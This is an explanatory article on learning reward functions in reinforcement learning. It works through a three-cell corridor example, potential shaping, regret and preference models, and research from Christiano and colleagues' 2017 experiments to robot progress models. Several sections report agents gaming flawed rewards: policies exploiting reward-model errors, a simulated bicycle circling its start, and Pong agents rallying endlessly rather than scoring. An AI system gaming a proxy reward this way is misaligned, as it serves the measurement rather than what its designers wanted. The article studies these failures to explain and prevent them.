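# Learning reward functions from rollouts, preferences and demonstrations in reinforcement learning

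## What a learned reward function is and how it can be tested

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and the reward function is the rule that produces it. In most textbook problems a programmer writes this rule, for example by giving points for each brick broken in a video game or each metre a simulated robot covers. When nobody can write the rule, a program can estimate it from data about what people want, usually by training a neural network. This estimate is called a learned reward function, and the agent learns to maximise the reward it gives. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for inferring a reward function from an expert's behaviour, and learned rewards have since become common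 in training language models.

### A corridor with three cells

Researchers usually write the problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP specifies the states the agent can be in, the actions it can take, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that earlier history doesn't affect these probabilities. The MDP also specifies where the agent starts, a reward R(s, a, s′) for taking action a in state s and landing in s′, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. The environment is the part of the MDP that the agent does not choose.

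In this example, a corridor has three cells, numbered 1 to 3. The agent starts in cell 1 and can step left or right. If it steps left from cell 1, it hits a wall and stays where it is. Stepping into cell 3 gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and every other step gives a reward of 0. The discount factor γ is 0.9, so a reward one step later counts for 90% as much.

A policy is the rule by which the agent picks its actions, and a rollout is the record of states and actions from running that policy. The return of a rollout is its discounted sum of rewards:

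G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Walking straight to cell 3 takes two steps and gives a return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. An agent that goes to cell 2, turns back, and then walks to the goal gets 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29, and one that never reaches the goal gets 0. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return, which here means always stepping right.

### Why learn a reward, and from what

The corridor's reward can be written in one line of code, but rewards for other tasks are harder to write. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. The robot's reward would have to be a function of its sensor readings, and it is hard to define a clean table as a function of camera pixels. A programmer can write an approximate reward, but an agent that optimises it will often find behaviour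 that scores well and that nobody wanted.

A reward function can be learned from three kinds of data instead of written by a programmer. The first is rollouts that a person or an instrument has labelled with numerical rewards, which the reward model learns to predict. The second is preference comparisons, in which a person watches two short segments of behaviour and picks the better one, and the reward model learns to give that segment the higher total reward. The third is expert demonstrations, for which inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour.

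Demonstrations require someone who can do the task, which rules out tasks such as controlling a robot with many joints and a body very unlike a human's. People can still compare attempts at such tasks, because comparing them only requires recognising good behaviour. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

### Fit, optimise, then repeat or stop

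The procedure is much the same for every kind of data. Training adjusts the parameters of a reward model, which maps a state and an action to a number, until the model fits the data. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy to maximise the model's output as if it were the real reward. The experimenter can stop there, or have people label some of the new policy's rollouts and repeat the process. Christiano and colleagues ran these steps at the same time, sending rollouts to the human judges, judgements to the reward model, and the updated model to the policy.

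Repeating the labelling and reward fitting helps because a policy in training reaches states that earlier policies did not. If every labelled rollout in the corridor came from an agent that stayed in cells 1 and 2, the labels would contain no information about the reward of 10 at the end, and the reward model's output there would be a guess. Stopping avoids the cost of more labels and makes policy learning easier, because the reward function stays fixed.

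These experiments often train the policy with a policy-gradient method. The method runs a policy that assigns a probability to each action, then estimates whether each action led to a better or worse result than expected from that state. It makes the better actions slightly more likely and the others slightly less, and repeats the process. Suppose the corridor agent starts out equally likely to step left or right at every step. From cell 2, its expected return is about 7.9. Stepping right brings 10, which is 2.1 better than expected, while stepping left brings about 5.8 on average, which is 2.1 worse. The update therefore makes stepping right more likely, and after many rounds the agent almost always does so. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient methods because they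 had worked well in earlier research where rewards changed during training, as they do with a reward model.

### Hiding a known reward

An agent's score on its own learned reward is not a useful measure of its performance, since a bad reward model may be very easy to satisfy. Experimenters therefore use tasks that already have a reward function, such as a standard video game, and treat that function as the ground truth. They hide it from the learner and use it to generate the training data. Reward labels are taken directly from it. For comparisons, a script adds up the ground-truth reward over each of two segments and labels the segment with the larger sum as preferred. For demonstrations, a policy trained on the ground truth can serve as the expert. The learner fits its reward model to this synthetic data and trains a policy on that model. The experimenters then score the policy with the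 ground-truth reward.

The policy trained on the learned reward is usually compared with a second policy, which the same algorithm trains directly on the ground-truth reward. Regret is the ground-truth return of the best policy minus that of the policy trained on the learned reward. In the corridor, the regret is 9 − 7.29 = 1.71 if the learned reward makes the agent go back and forth once before reaching the goal, and 9 if it keeps the agent out of cell 3 altogether.

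Many environments end the episode when the agent fails, and Christiano and colleagues found that this reveals information about the task even when the reward is hidden. They removed such endings, so a robot that fell over had to learn from the labels that falling was bad.

This approach is still used. In *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026), a hidden reward that the agent never has access to generates every preference label. *PrefCLM* (2024) describes such scripted teachers as the norm in preference-based work, mostly because they make benchmarking easier. They are inexpensive and can answer the same questions for every method being compared.

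A good grade on synthetic labels shows that a method can recover a useful reward when the labels come from a reward function in the way the method assumes. This is useful to know because a method that fails under these conditions is unlikely to work elsewhere. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) tests each model of preference first on labels that the same model generated, then on human labels.

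But people may not judge clips the way the script does. Suppose that in one two-step corridor clip the agent bumps into the wall and then steps to cell 2, and in another it steps to cell 2 and then back to cell 1. Both clips contain zero reward, so a script that adds up rewards scores them as a tie. A person would probably prefer the clip that ends next to the goal. People also make mistakes and get bored. Experimenters can imitate some of this. *RIME* (2024) lists scripted teachers that flip a fixed share of their answers or give most weight to the end of a clip. But experimenters still have to guess which human failings to include.

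A few experiments have compared human and synthetic labels. In the simulated robot tasks of 2017, human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, but each human result came from a single run per task. *MENTOR* (2024) reports that human and synthetic labels disagreed in 10% to 20% of cases and that agents learned at similar speeds from either. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared them on seven datasets and got an average score of 78.6 with labels from a scripted teacher and 75.5 with human labels. Two datasets of a walking robot account for the whole gap. On one of them, the score was 108.1 with the scripted teacher and 90.8 with human labels. Across the other five datasets, the average score was slightly higher with human labels.

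So synthetic labels look like a fair substitute for human labels on tasks of this type. I would not extend that conclusion to other tasks. The 2017 contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the goal before judging any clips, so they were aiming at roughly the target that the hidden reward encodes. Where people disagree about what good behaviour is, or cannot tell from a short clip, there is no hidden reward to check against. The test is therefore possible only on tasks that already have a reward function, where there is no need to learn one.

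The grade also depends on both the reward model and the policy learner. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2020) points out that a low grade may mean that the reward model is wrong or only that the policy learner failed to optimise a correct one. A high grade can mislead too. Suppose a user ranks three destinations in the order A, B, C, but the reward model has learned the order A, C, B. The agent goes to A and gets a high grade, but if the road to A is closed, it goes to C, the destination the user likes least.

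### Different numbers, same best policy

It might seem simpler to skip the policy and compare the learned reward with the ground truth number by number. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed why that does not work. Multiplying a reward function by a positive constant leaves the best policies unchanged. So does potential shaping, in which one picks any function Φ that assigns a number (a "potential") to each state and adds the discounted difference between the potentials at the two ends of each step. In the form that Gleave and colleagues use, two bounded rewards are equivalent if, for some λ > 0 and some bounded Φ,

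R′(s, a, s′) = λR(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

We can check this on the corridor by keeping λ at 1 and setting the potentials of cells 1, 2 and 3 to 10, 20 and 0.

| Step | Ground-truth reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 → 1 (into the wall) | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 |
| 1 → 2 | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 20 − 10 = 8 |
| 2 → 1 | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 20 = −11 |
| 2 → 3 (the goal) | 10 | 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 20 = −10 |

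The agent should still go straight to cell 3, even though arriving at the goal now gives a reward of −10, which looks like a reward for some other task. The direct walk returns 8 + 0.9 × (−10) = −1, the walk with one detour returns −2.71, and bumping into the wall forever returns −10. The old returns were 9, 7.29 and 0, so each has dropped by exactly 10 and their order is the same.

The drop is uniform because the intermediate potentials cancel. Each step adds a discounted potential for the cell it enters, and the next step subtracts the same amount for leaving it. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) gives the remainder after T steps as γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The first term approaches zero as the rollout continues indefinitely, and the second depends only on the starting state, which the policy does not affect.

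*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) states that when episodes end, the potential of a terminal state should be zero. If cell 3 had a potential of −20 instead, the direct walk would return −17.2 and staying put would still return −10, so the agent would do best by never reaching cell 3. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) states the invariance to scaling for learners without regularisation, meaning without an extra term in the objective. This condition matters because some algorithms add a bonus for acting unpredictably, and doubling the reward halves the relative weight of that bonus.

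Shaping can also make a task easier. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the 1999 paper, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, suggest setting each state's potential to the best return available from that state, which is 9 in cell 1 and 10 in cell 2. Every correct step then gives a reward of 0, while bumping the wall gives −0.9 and turning back gives −1.9. The agent can therefore detect a mistake without reaching the goal. A policy may train faster on a learned reward with this shape than on the ground-truth reward.

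Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other change to the reward can alter which policy is best in some environment. Klassen's slides describe a simulated bicycle that Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained in 1998 with a reward for riding towards the goal and no penalty for riding away. It rode in circles around the starting point. The same problem arises in the corridor if every step to the right adds 3 to the ground truth. The direct walk then returns 14.7, but shuttling between cells 1 and 2 forever returns about 15.8.

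That bonus changes no entry in the table by more than 3, yet it makes the agent lose all of its return, a regret of 9. The potentials change every entry, one of them by 20, but the regret is zero. Because a learned reward can differ from the true one in every entry and still lead to an optimal policy, a fair comparison must either compare the policies that the two rewards produce or remove differences in scale and shaping first, as the EPIC distance of Gleave and colleagues does.

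## Regression on rollouts labelled with rewards

The most direct way to learn a reward function is to treat it as an ordinary prediction problem, in which the model predicts the reward label on each step of a rollout. With N labelled steps, the usual loss is the mean squared error

L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ (r̂_θ(sᵢ, aᵢ, sᵢ′) − rᵢ)²

where r̂_θ is the reward model with parameters θ, and rᵢ is the label on step i. Training adjusts θ to make the loss small. If several people label the same step differently, the lowest loss comes from predicting the average of their labels.

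Sometimes a label covers a whole segment because the reward for each step is unknown. The model still outputs one number per step, and the loss compares the sum of those numbers with the label, so the model has to learn each step's reward from the totals. In the corridor, the segment 1 → 2 → 3 has an undiscounted total of 10, which a model can fit equally well by giving each step 5 or by giving the first 0 and the second 10. If the data also include a segment in which the agent bumps the wall twice, for a total of 0, then a bump must be worth 0. If another segment has one bump followed by a step to cell 2, also for a total of 0, then that step must be worth 0 too, and the step into cell 3 must be worth the whole 10.

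### What random rollouts contain and what they miss

Random rollouts are the easiest data to collect, since a random policy needs no training and no expert. They also contain plenty of mistakes, which must be in the model's training data for it to score mistakes correctly. But they rarely get far from the starting state.

Suppose reaching a goal takes ten correct choices in a row, each between two actions, and only the last step gives a reward of 1. A random rollout reaches the goal with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. A dataset of 1,000 such rollouts therefore has a (1023/1024)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 38% chance of containing none that reach the goal. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,070 rollouts, or about 3.1 million if the goal requires twenty choices.

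If no rollout in the dataset reaches the goal, every label is 0, and a model that outputs 0 everywhere has zero loss. This model is useless because it predicts the same return for every policy. Testing it on new random rollouts may not expose the problem, since those can easily miss the goal too. Even if one of the 1,000 rollouts succeeds, only one step in 10,000 has a nonzero label, and the always-zero model has a mean squared error of 0.0001.

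In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) wanted to compare reward functions on small samples of steps from a simulated task where an agent steers to a goal while avoiding bouncing balls. Samples from a random policy often contained only zero rewards, which left the comparison undefined, so they switched to steps from an expert policy.

Expert rollouts reach the goal but contain few mistakes for a reward model to learn from, so many projects mix rollouts from several sources or keep collecting data as the policy improves. In their 2017 experiments on simulated robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues took a quarter of their comparisons from a randomly initialised policy and the rest from later in training. Reward models trained only on early data did poorly.

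### Segment totals against comparisons

Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons worked much better than regression on simulated robot tasks, with 700 labels per run and five runs per task. They tested this in an ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a method to see how much it matters. In this ablation, called "target", a script supplied the true total reward of each segment, and the model was fitted to these totals by mean squared error. One might have expected the opposite result, since numerical labels contain more information than comparisons. Anyone who knows the totals of two segments also knows which is larger.

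Their explanation is that the scale of the rewards varies a lot, which makes the regression harder. Suppose the total rewards of a robot's segments range from 1 to 1,000. Predicting 900 for a segment worth 1,000 adds 10,000 to the sum of squared errors. Predicting 2 and 1 for segments worth 1 and 2 adds only 2, even though an untrained policy may produce only segments of that size and need them ranked correctly to improve. A comparison records only which total is larger.

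Totals and comparisons gave quite different results on individual Atari games, but neither was consistently better. Christiano and colleagues clipped the game rewards to between −1 and 1, so the model in effect only had to predict whether a reward was positive, negative or zero. They could not clip the rewards for the robots, where the relative size of rewards matters for learning.

Wulfe and colleagues got the opposite result on Reacher, a task in which a simulated robot arm has to touch a target. They trained policies with PPO on several reward functions and measured their return under the ground-truth reward. The average return was 82.4 for policies trained on the ground truth, 82.3 for those trained on a reward model fitted by regression, and 32.8 for those trained on one fitted to synthetic comparisons. In the bouncing-ball task, the gap between the two learned reward models was smaller,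 12.0 against 10.8.

The amount and type of data probably account for much of the disagreement. The 2017 ablation had 700 reward totals, each covering 15 to 60 steps. Wulfe and colleagues had an exact reward for each of four million steps, so their model never had to divide a total among steps. Regression works well with data like that, but people are unlikely to provide it, since four million labels at one per second would take 46 days without a break.

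### A wrong rule that trained good policies

A reward model trained on the exact reward for every step may still not learn the rule that produced those rewards. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) fitted reward models to ground-truth rewards on rollouts from expert policies, then examined what the models had learned.

Their simplest environment, CoinFlipGoal, is a small grid that the model receives as an 11 × 11 greyscale image. A goal block appears at random in the top left or bottom right, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for moving onto it and 0 otherwise. The environment's code locates the goal in the image before the step and checks whether the agent covers it in the image after the step.

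Michaud and colleagues drew saliency maps, which show how strongly the predicted reward responds to a small change in each pixel. The prediction depended mainly on the image after the step and hardly at all on the image before it, so the model could not be following the environment's rule. They guessed that it had learned to output 0 if a goal block was visible after the step and 1 if none was. On CoinFlipGoal this always gives the right reward, because the block disappears only when the agent stands on it.

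To check, they fed the model images that could not occur in CoinFlipGoal. With the goal block deleted, the output was close to 1 instead of 0. With two blocks on the grid and the agent on one of them, it was close to 0 instead of 1. With many blocks, it was negative. Adding random rollouts to the training data would not have corrected the model, because the two rules agree on every step that any policy can produce in CoinFlipGoal.

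They then moved the model to TwoGoals, a version of the grid with a block in both corners. There it wrongly output about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly below 0 for everything else. Yet PPO policies trained on these outputs got almost the same ground-truth return as policies trained on the true reward, because the output was still higher for reaching a goal than for not reaching one. Michaud and colleagues also describe how the policy would fail if the grid contained an object that removed all the goal blocks when touched. An agent trained on the learned reward would go to that object, and its true return would be 0.

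For Atari games, they blurred one region of the screen at a time and measured how much the predicted reward changed. The ball mattered most in Breakout, and the score display mattered most in Seaquest, a submarine game. Seaquest updates the score display at the same time as it gives the reward, so the model could predict the reward just by detecting a change in the digits. Breakout updates the display one step later, too late to help with the prediction. Christiano and colleagues had blacked out the score in their Atari experiments to prevent this shortcut.

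Hiding the score left the outputs of the Breakout model unchanged and made those of the Seaquest model much noisier. Michaud and colleagues then trained PPO policies for ten million steps and scored them on the ground truth:

| Game | Trained on the true reward | Trained on the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score visible | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout, score hidden | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest, score visible | 1746.0 | 712.0 |
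| Seaquest, score hidden | 934.0 | 540.0 |

A policy trained with the noisy Seaquest model still reached 58% of the return achieved by training on the true reward. The Breakout model tracked the ball and gave the right outputs at the right times, but policies trained with it reached only 35% to 39%. Hiding the score also lowered the returns of policies trained on the true reward, so the reward model cannot account for the whole drop. Saliency maps helped to find wrong rules that the models had learned, but they did not predict policy performance well. They treat all changes in a model's output alike, including changes that don't affect the best policy.

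### Rewards that people draw

Typing a number for each step is slow. In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019) had annotators at DeepMind scrub through a video of a robot arm and draw a curve between 0 and 1 showing how close the robot was to finishing the task. Values in a band at the top of the scale marked frames in which the robot had succeeded. One person could label hundreds of frames a minute this way.

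The annotators agreed on which moments within an episode were better, but they often drew their curves on different scales. Cabi and colleagues therefore trained the model on comparisons between frames from the same episode instead of regressing on the drawn values. If two frames differed by more than 0.2 in the sketch, the loss pushed the model's outputs at least 0.1 apart in the same direction. A second term pushed the output above 0.9 for successful frames and below 0.7 for the rest. Differences in scale had also been the suspected problem in the "target" ablation, where the labels came from a script and contained no human error.

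People sketched rewards for 894 episodes of a task that involved lifting a green object. The reward model then labelled about 38,000 stored episodes, many from other tasks, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trained a policy on this data without running the robot. The policy lifted the object in 80% of trials with familiar shapes and 50% with shapes it had never seen. A policy for stacking one object on another succeeded in 60% and 40% of trials. Each figure comes from only ten starting positions, so the uncertainty is large.

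About a third of the stored episodes came from a script that moved the gripper to random places, usually through empty space, and opened and closed it at random times. Even so, when Cabi and colleagues kept the reward model fixed and removed these episodes from the policy's training data, success at lifting unseen objects fell from 50% to 20%, and at stacking them from 40% to 30%. Random rollouts may therefore help train the policy even when they contain little information about the reward.

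The first reward models had gaps in coverage and gave high rewards to some unwanted behaviour. The policies learned to exploit these errors, which Cabi and colleagues called "delusions". Annotators sketched episodes that showed the problem, and the team retrained both the reward model and the policy. This usually took two or three rounds per task. Sketching also suits fewer tasks than comparison, because people must be able to tell which of two moments is nearer the goal. Cabi and colleagues expected it to be hard to use for walking, which is repetitive, or for tasks where speed matters.

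### Progress labels since 2025

More recent work in robotics often replaces the drawn curve with automatically computed labels. According to the survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu et al., 2026), the most common method labels later frames of a successful demonstration as closer to completion. A frame halfway through the recording might get a label of 0.5. This gives a regression target for every frame without human labelling, but it assumes that the robot makes progress at a steady rate.

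In *SARM*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) note that flattening a T-shirt takes a varying number of movements, so labelling frames by the fraction of the episode elapsed can give the same flat shirt a label anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. They instead had people mark where each subtask began and ended, then computed the average share of the time that each subtask took across the dataset. A frame's label is the total share of the finished subtasks, plus the current subtask's share multiplied by the fraction of it that has elapsed. If picking up, flattening and folding take 10%, 50% and 40% of the time on average, a frame halfway through folding gets 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, however long the flattening took.

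On held-out demonstrations, their model had a mean squared error of 0.009, compared with 0.019 for ReWiND, an earlier model that uses elapsed time. They also used each model to sort 36 rollouts from trained policies into successes, partial successes and failures. Their model classified 35 correctly and ReWiND classified 27 correctly.

One of their ablations shows why error on demonstrations can be misleading. The full method adds rewound video to the training data to give the model examples of progress being undone. Without it, the error on demonstrations was slightly lower, at 0.008, but the model sorted only 30 of the 36 rollouts correctly and scored failures too high. Successful demonstrations contain few setbacks, so a model can fit them well without learning to recognise one.

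Chen and colleagues then used predicted progress to decide how much weight each piece of a demonstration should have when a policy learned to imitate it. After 40,000 training steps, the policies folded shirts this often:

| Demonstrations used | Starting from a flat shirt | Starting from a crumpled shirt |
|---|---|---|
| All, with equal weight | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Only those under two minutes | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
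| All, weighted by ReWiND | 6 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| All, weighted by the *SARM* model | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

The better reward model produced the better policy, although twelve trials per cell is a small sample. These policies imitated selected data rather than maximising the learned reward, so they had less opportunity to exploit its errors than a reinforcement learning agent would have. Chen and colleagues also trained a policy by reinforcement learning with their reward model, but on a simpler, simulated pick-and-place task.

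Several models from 2026 combine different kinds of labels. Zhang and colleagues describe RoboReward, which fine-tunes a model that processes images and text to score rollouts against a written rubric, and Robometer, which learns from progress labels, success labels and preferences together. They caution that a policy can improve even when the reward model measures progress inaccurately, because exploration and the policy's design also affect the result.

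*RARM* (2026) removes the need for labels on each new task. It trains a model once on general videos to compare images by their order in time, then uses it to score a robot's progress against one successful demonstration. Policies trained by reinforcement learning on this reward had the highest overall success rates among the methods tested on nine simulated and four real tasks. The gains were particularly large on long tasks such as folding cloth, where existing progress models can give high rewards to states that look right but are physically wrong.

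According to *Event2Reward* (2026), a model trained on elapsed-time labels may also keep predicting progress while a robot stalls or moves backwards, and therefore reward it for doing so. *Event2Reward* keeps the time labels for successful demonstrations and adds comparisons between moments in the same rollout, including failed rollouts. This improved the resulting policies more than adding preferences between whole rollouts did.

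## Learning from pairwise preferences: the 2017 experiments of Christiano and colleagues

Researchers had learned rewards from comparisons before 2017, but on much simpler problems. Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag published a method for learning policies from preferences in 2011. In 2012, Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli published one that learned from judgments about which of two trajectories was better. According to Christiano and colleagues, the 2012 method assumed that the reward measured closeness to an unknown target policy built from hand-written features, and it used synthetic labels.

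Christiano and colleagues wanted to train neural networks on Atari games and on simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom, without hand-written features. Akrour's methods from 2012 and 2014 had used comparisons of whole rollouts. Christiano and colleagues used comparisons of short clips, which are quicker to judge, so they could collect about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times the human effort.

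### From clips to a reward model

The three processes outlined in Section 1 (training the policy, collecting people's comparisons and fitting the reward model) ran asynchronously, so the reward kept changing as the policy trained. A person compared two clips at a time, taken from the policy's rollouts and lasting one to two seconds each. The policy was trained with policy-gradient methods, TRPO for the robots and A2C for the Atari games. Later experiments used PPO instead.

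The person could pick either clip, call a tie or answer "can't tell". Each answer took three to five seconds on average. The software discarded the "can't tell" answers and counted a tie as half a vote for each clip.

To learn from these votes, the reward model needs a rule that turns rewards into a predicted choice. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It works like Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how likely each is to win. If R₁ and R₂ are the sums of the reward model's outputs over the two clips, the predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

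P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁))

With totals of 3 and 2, this gives 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) ≈ 0.73. Totals of 103 and 102 would give the same answer, because only the difference matters.

People sometimes press the wrong key even when the right answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers were random, which lowers the predicted probability from 0.73 to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.71.

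Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's answer. In this example the loss is 0.35 if the person picks clip 1 and 1.23 if the person picks clip 2. After a vote for clip 1, training raises the rewards along clip 1 and lowers those along clip 2, and a vote for clip 2 does the reverse. Over many comparisons, steps that often appear in winning clips get higher rewards.

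The allowance for random answers matters most when the totals are far apart. With totals of 10 and 0, a vote for the clip with the lower total has a loss of about 10 under the plain formula, so one mistaken vote can distort the model. With the allowance, the loss is about 3.

The reward model was an ensemble of three networks. Each trained on its own random resample of the comparisons, and the method normalised their outputs and averaged them. The networks tend to disagree more where data are scarce, which gave the experimenters a simple way to choose which pairs of clips to show people. The software drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and kept the ones on which the networks disagreed most. A pair was likely to go to a person if the networks gave clip 1 a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of being preferred, but not if they gave it 52%, 50% and 48%, even though the average prediction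 is 50% in both cases.

The timing of the questions was a compromise between giving the policy a decent reward model from the start and collecting labels later, when it reached new states. On the robot tasks, the rate of labelling therefore started high and fell to half its initial value after two million steps. On Atari, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model on 500 comparisons from an untrained policy before policy learning began, to reduce the risk that the policy would irreversibly learn bad behaviour from an untrained reward model.

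### Why the episodes never ended

As mentioned in section 1, episodes that end on failure can reveal the goal to an agent that cannot see the reward. For example, if every learned reward is positive, the agent will learn to stay upright because longer episodes earn more reward, regardless of how falling is labeled.

Comparisons make this problem worse because they don't determine the overall level of the reward. Suppose the learned reward in the corridor is the ground truth plus 2 on every step. Every two-step clip gains 4, so the learned reward fits the comparisons exactly as well as the ground truth does. But the direct walk to cell 3 returns 2 + 0.9 × 12 = 12.8, and then the episode ends. An agent that bumps into the wall forever gets 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20, so it does better by never reaching the goal.

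If the episode instead continues after the goal, with the agent staying in cell 3 and receiving the extra 2 on every step, the direct walk returns 29 and again beats the wall. The constant now adds 20 to every return, so it does not change their order. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* suggests that this weakness may partly explain why researchers often give every episode the same length.

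On the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues replaced episode endings with a penalty that the reward model had to learn from the labels. On Atari, they hid lost lives and game endings from the agent, so it experienced one continuous game. They also normalized the learned reward to have a mean of zero. A method that depends on such changes is harder to use on tasks that naturally end, such as delivering a parcel.

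### Robots, Atari games and a backflip

On eight simulated robot tasks, policies trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched those trained on the true reward, although training was less stable. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, they did slightly better than policies trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was better shaped, because it also gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before a high reward.

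Human labels were usually a little less effective than synthetic ones, but they worked clearly better on Ant, a four-legged robot. The labellers had instructions to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The true reward included a similar bonus, but the labellers' judgements of posture proved more useful.

The seven Atari games were harder, and people made 5,500 comparisons for each. With only 3,300 synthetic labels, agents performed nearly as well on BeamRider and Pong as agents trained on the true reward. They approached that performance more slowly on Seaquest and Qbert, and never reached it on Space Invaders and Breakout. Training on human labels often worked about as well as training on 40% fewer synthetic labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest possible reasons, including mistakes, inconsistency between contractors working on the same run, and bursts of labelling that covered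 only a narrow part of the game.

Training on human labels failed most clearly on Qbert, a game in which the player hops around a pyramid changing the colour of its blocks. The policy trained on these labels never got past the first level. A policy trained on synthetic labels did much better, so the method could learn the game. Christiano and colleagues think that people may have found short Qbert clips too confusing to judge.

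In the racing game Enduro, the policy trained on human labels beat the one trained on the true reward. The true reward comes from passing other cars, which a policy acting at random rarely manages, so learning from it is slow, whereas people tended to favour any progress towards passing a car. Enduro and Ant are good evidence that human judgements can contain useful information that the benchmark's reward lacks. But each human result came from one run, so the size of these gains is uncertain.

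The labels covered less than 1% of the agent's interactions with the environment. For an Atari game, five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage would have cost about $36, compared with about $25 for computing.

Christiano and colleagues then tried goals for which they had no reward function. A one-legged simulated robot, Hopper, learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons. In Enduro, a policy learned from 1,300 comparisons to keep level with other cars for much of the time, although changes in the background disrupted this. The researchers made these comparisons themselves and, with no reward function to score the results, could judge them only by watching videos. Watching is enough to check a backflip but would miss subtler errors.

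### Asking all the questions at the start

Christiano and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered by removing them one at a time, using synthetic labels. One ablation, mentioned in the last section, replaced comparisons with segment totals. The most revealing ablation collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training instead of throughout.

In Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but never tried to win them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. An untrained player loses almost every point, so early clips probably contain many lost points and hardly any won ones. A reward model can learn from them that missing the ball is bad, but it has little chance to learn that getting it past the opponent is good. If it learns only the first, the policy can't earn more reward than it gets from an endless rally.

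If people keep comparing new clips as training continues, some of those clips will show the rallies. The reward model can then learn from comparisons between a rally and a won point, and the policy can progress beyond rallying. More labels on clips of the same untrained player would have helped little, because the early reward model was already accurate on the clips it had trained on.

Choosing queries by disagreement was less successful, and on some tasks it gave worse results than choosing clips at random. Disagreement between the networks shows how uncertain their predictions are for a pair, but not whether the answer would help the policy. The networks can disagree as much about a pair of odd clips that no good policy would produce as about an important pair. Christiano and colleagues called the method a crude approximation and would have preferred to estimate the expected value of each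 answer.

Christiano and colleagues also tried single frames instead of clips on the robot tasks, but they would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results. Longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on, so the researchers used the shortest length at which judging time began to grow in proportion to clip length.

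### Do people add up rewards?

The Bradley-Terry formula, as used here, assumes that people judge a clip by its total reward. In the corridor example from Section 1, a clip in which the agent bumps into the wall and then steps to cell 2 has the same total reward as one in which it steps to cell 2 and turns back, but people would probably prefer the first.

Bradley Knox, Stephane Hatgis-Kessell and four coauthors proposed an alternative in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. They assume that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how much return the agent's choices gave up compared with acting optimally. (This is the regret of a clip, whereas elsewhere regret compares whole policies.) For one step from state s to s′ with no randomness in the environment, it is

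regret = V\*(s) − [r + γV\*(s′)]

where V\*(s) is the best return available from state s. In the corridor, V\* is 9 in cell 1 and 10 in cell 2. Bumping the wall has a regret of 9 − 0.9 × 9 = 0.9, turning back has a regret of 10 − 0.9 × 9 = 1.9, and stepping towards the goal has a regret of 0. The clip with the bump therefore totals 0.9 and the other totals 1.9. Putting minus these totals into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the first clip a 73% chance of winning.

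The two models also differ in how they account for luck. A winning lottery ticket brings a high reward, but buying it was still a bad decision if the odds were poor. The summed-reward model predicts that people will prefer the clip with the win, while the regret model predicts that they will prefer the clip with the better decision.

The researchers tested both models on human preferences, using a game in which a van crosses a 10 × 10 grid to a destination, past coins, roadblocks and sheep. They taught participants the rewards as sums of money, then asked them to compare clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. The summed-reward model had a cross-entropy loss of 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, compared with 0.69 for guessing 50% every time.

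That improvement is real but modest. A loss of 0.57 corresponds to a typical probability of about 57% for the answer a person gave, against 54% for the summed-reward model. More convincingly, among pairs with the same difference in total reward, people tended to favour the clip that improved the van's position more, which the summed-reward model cannot explain.

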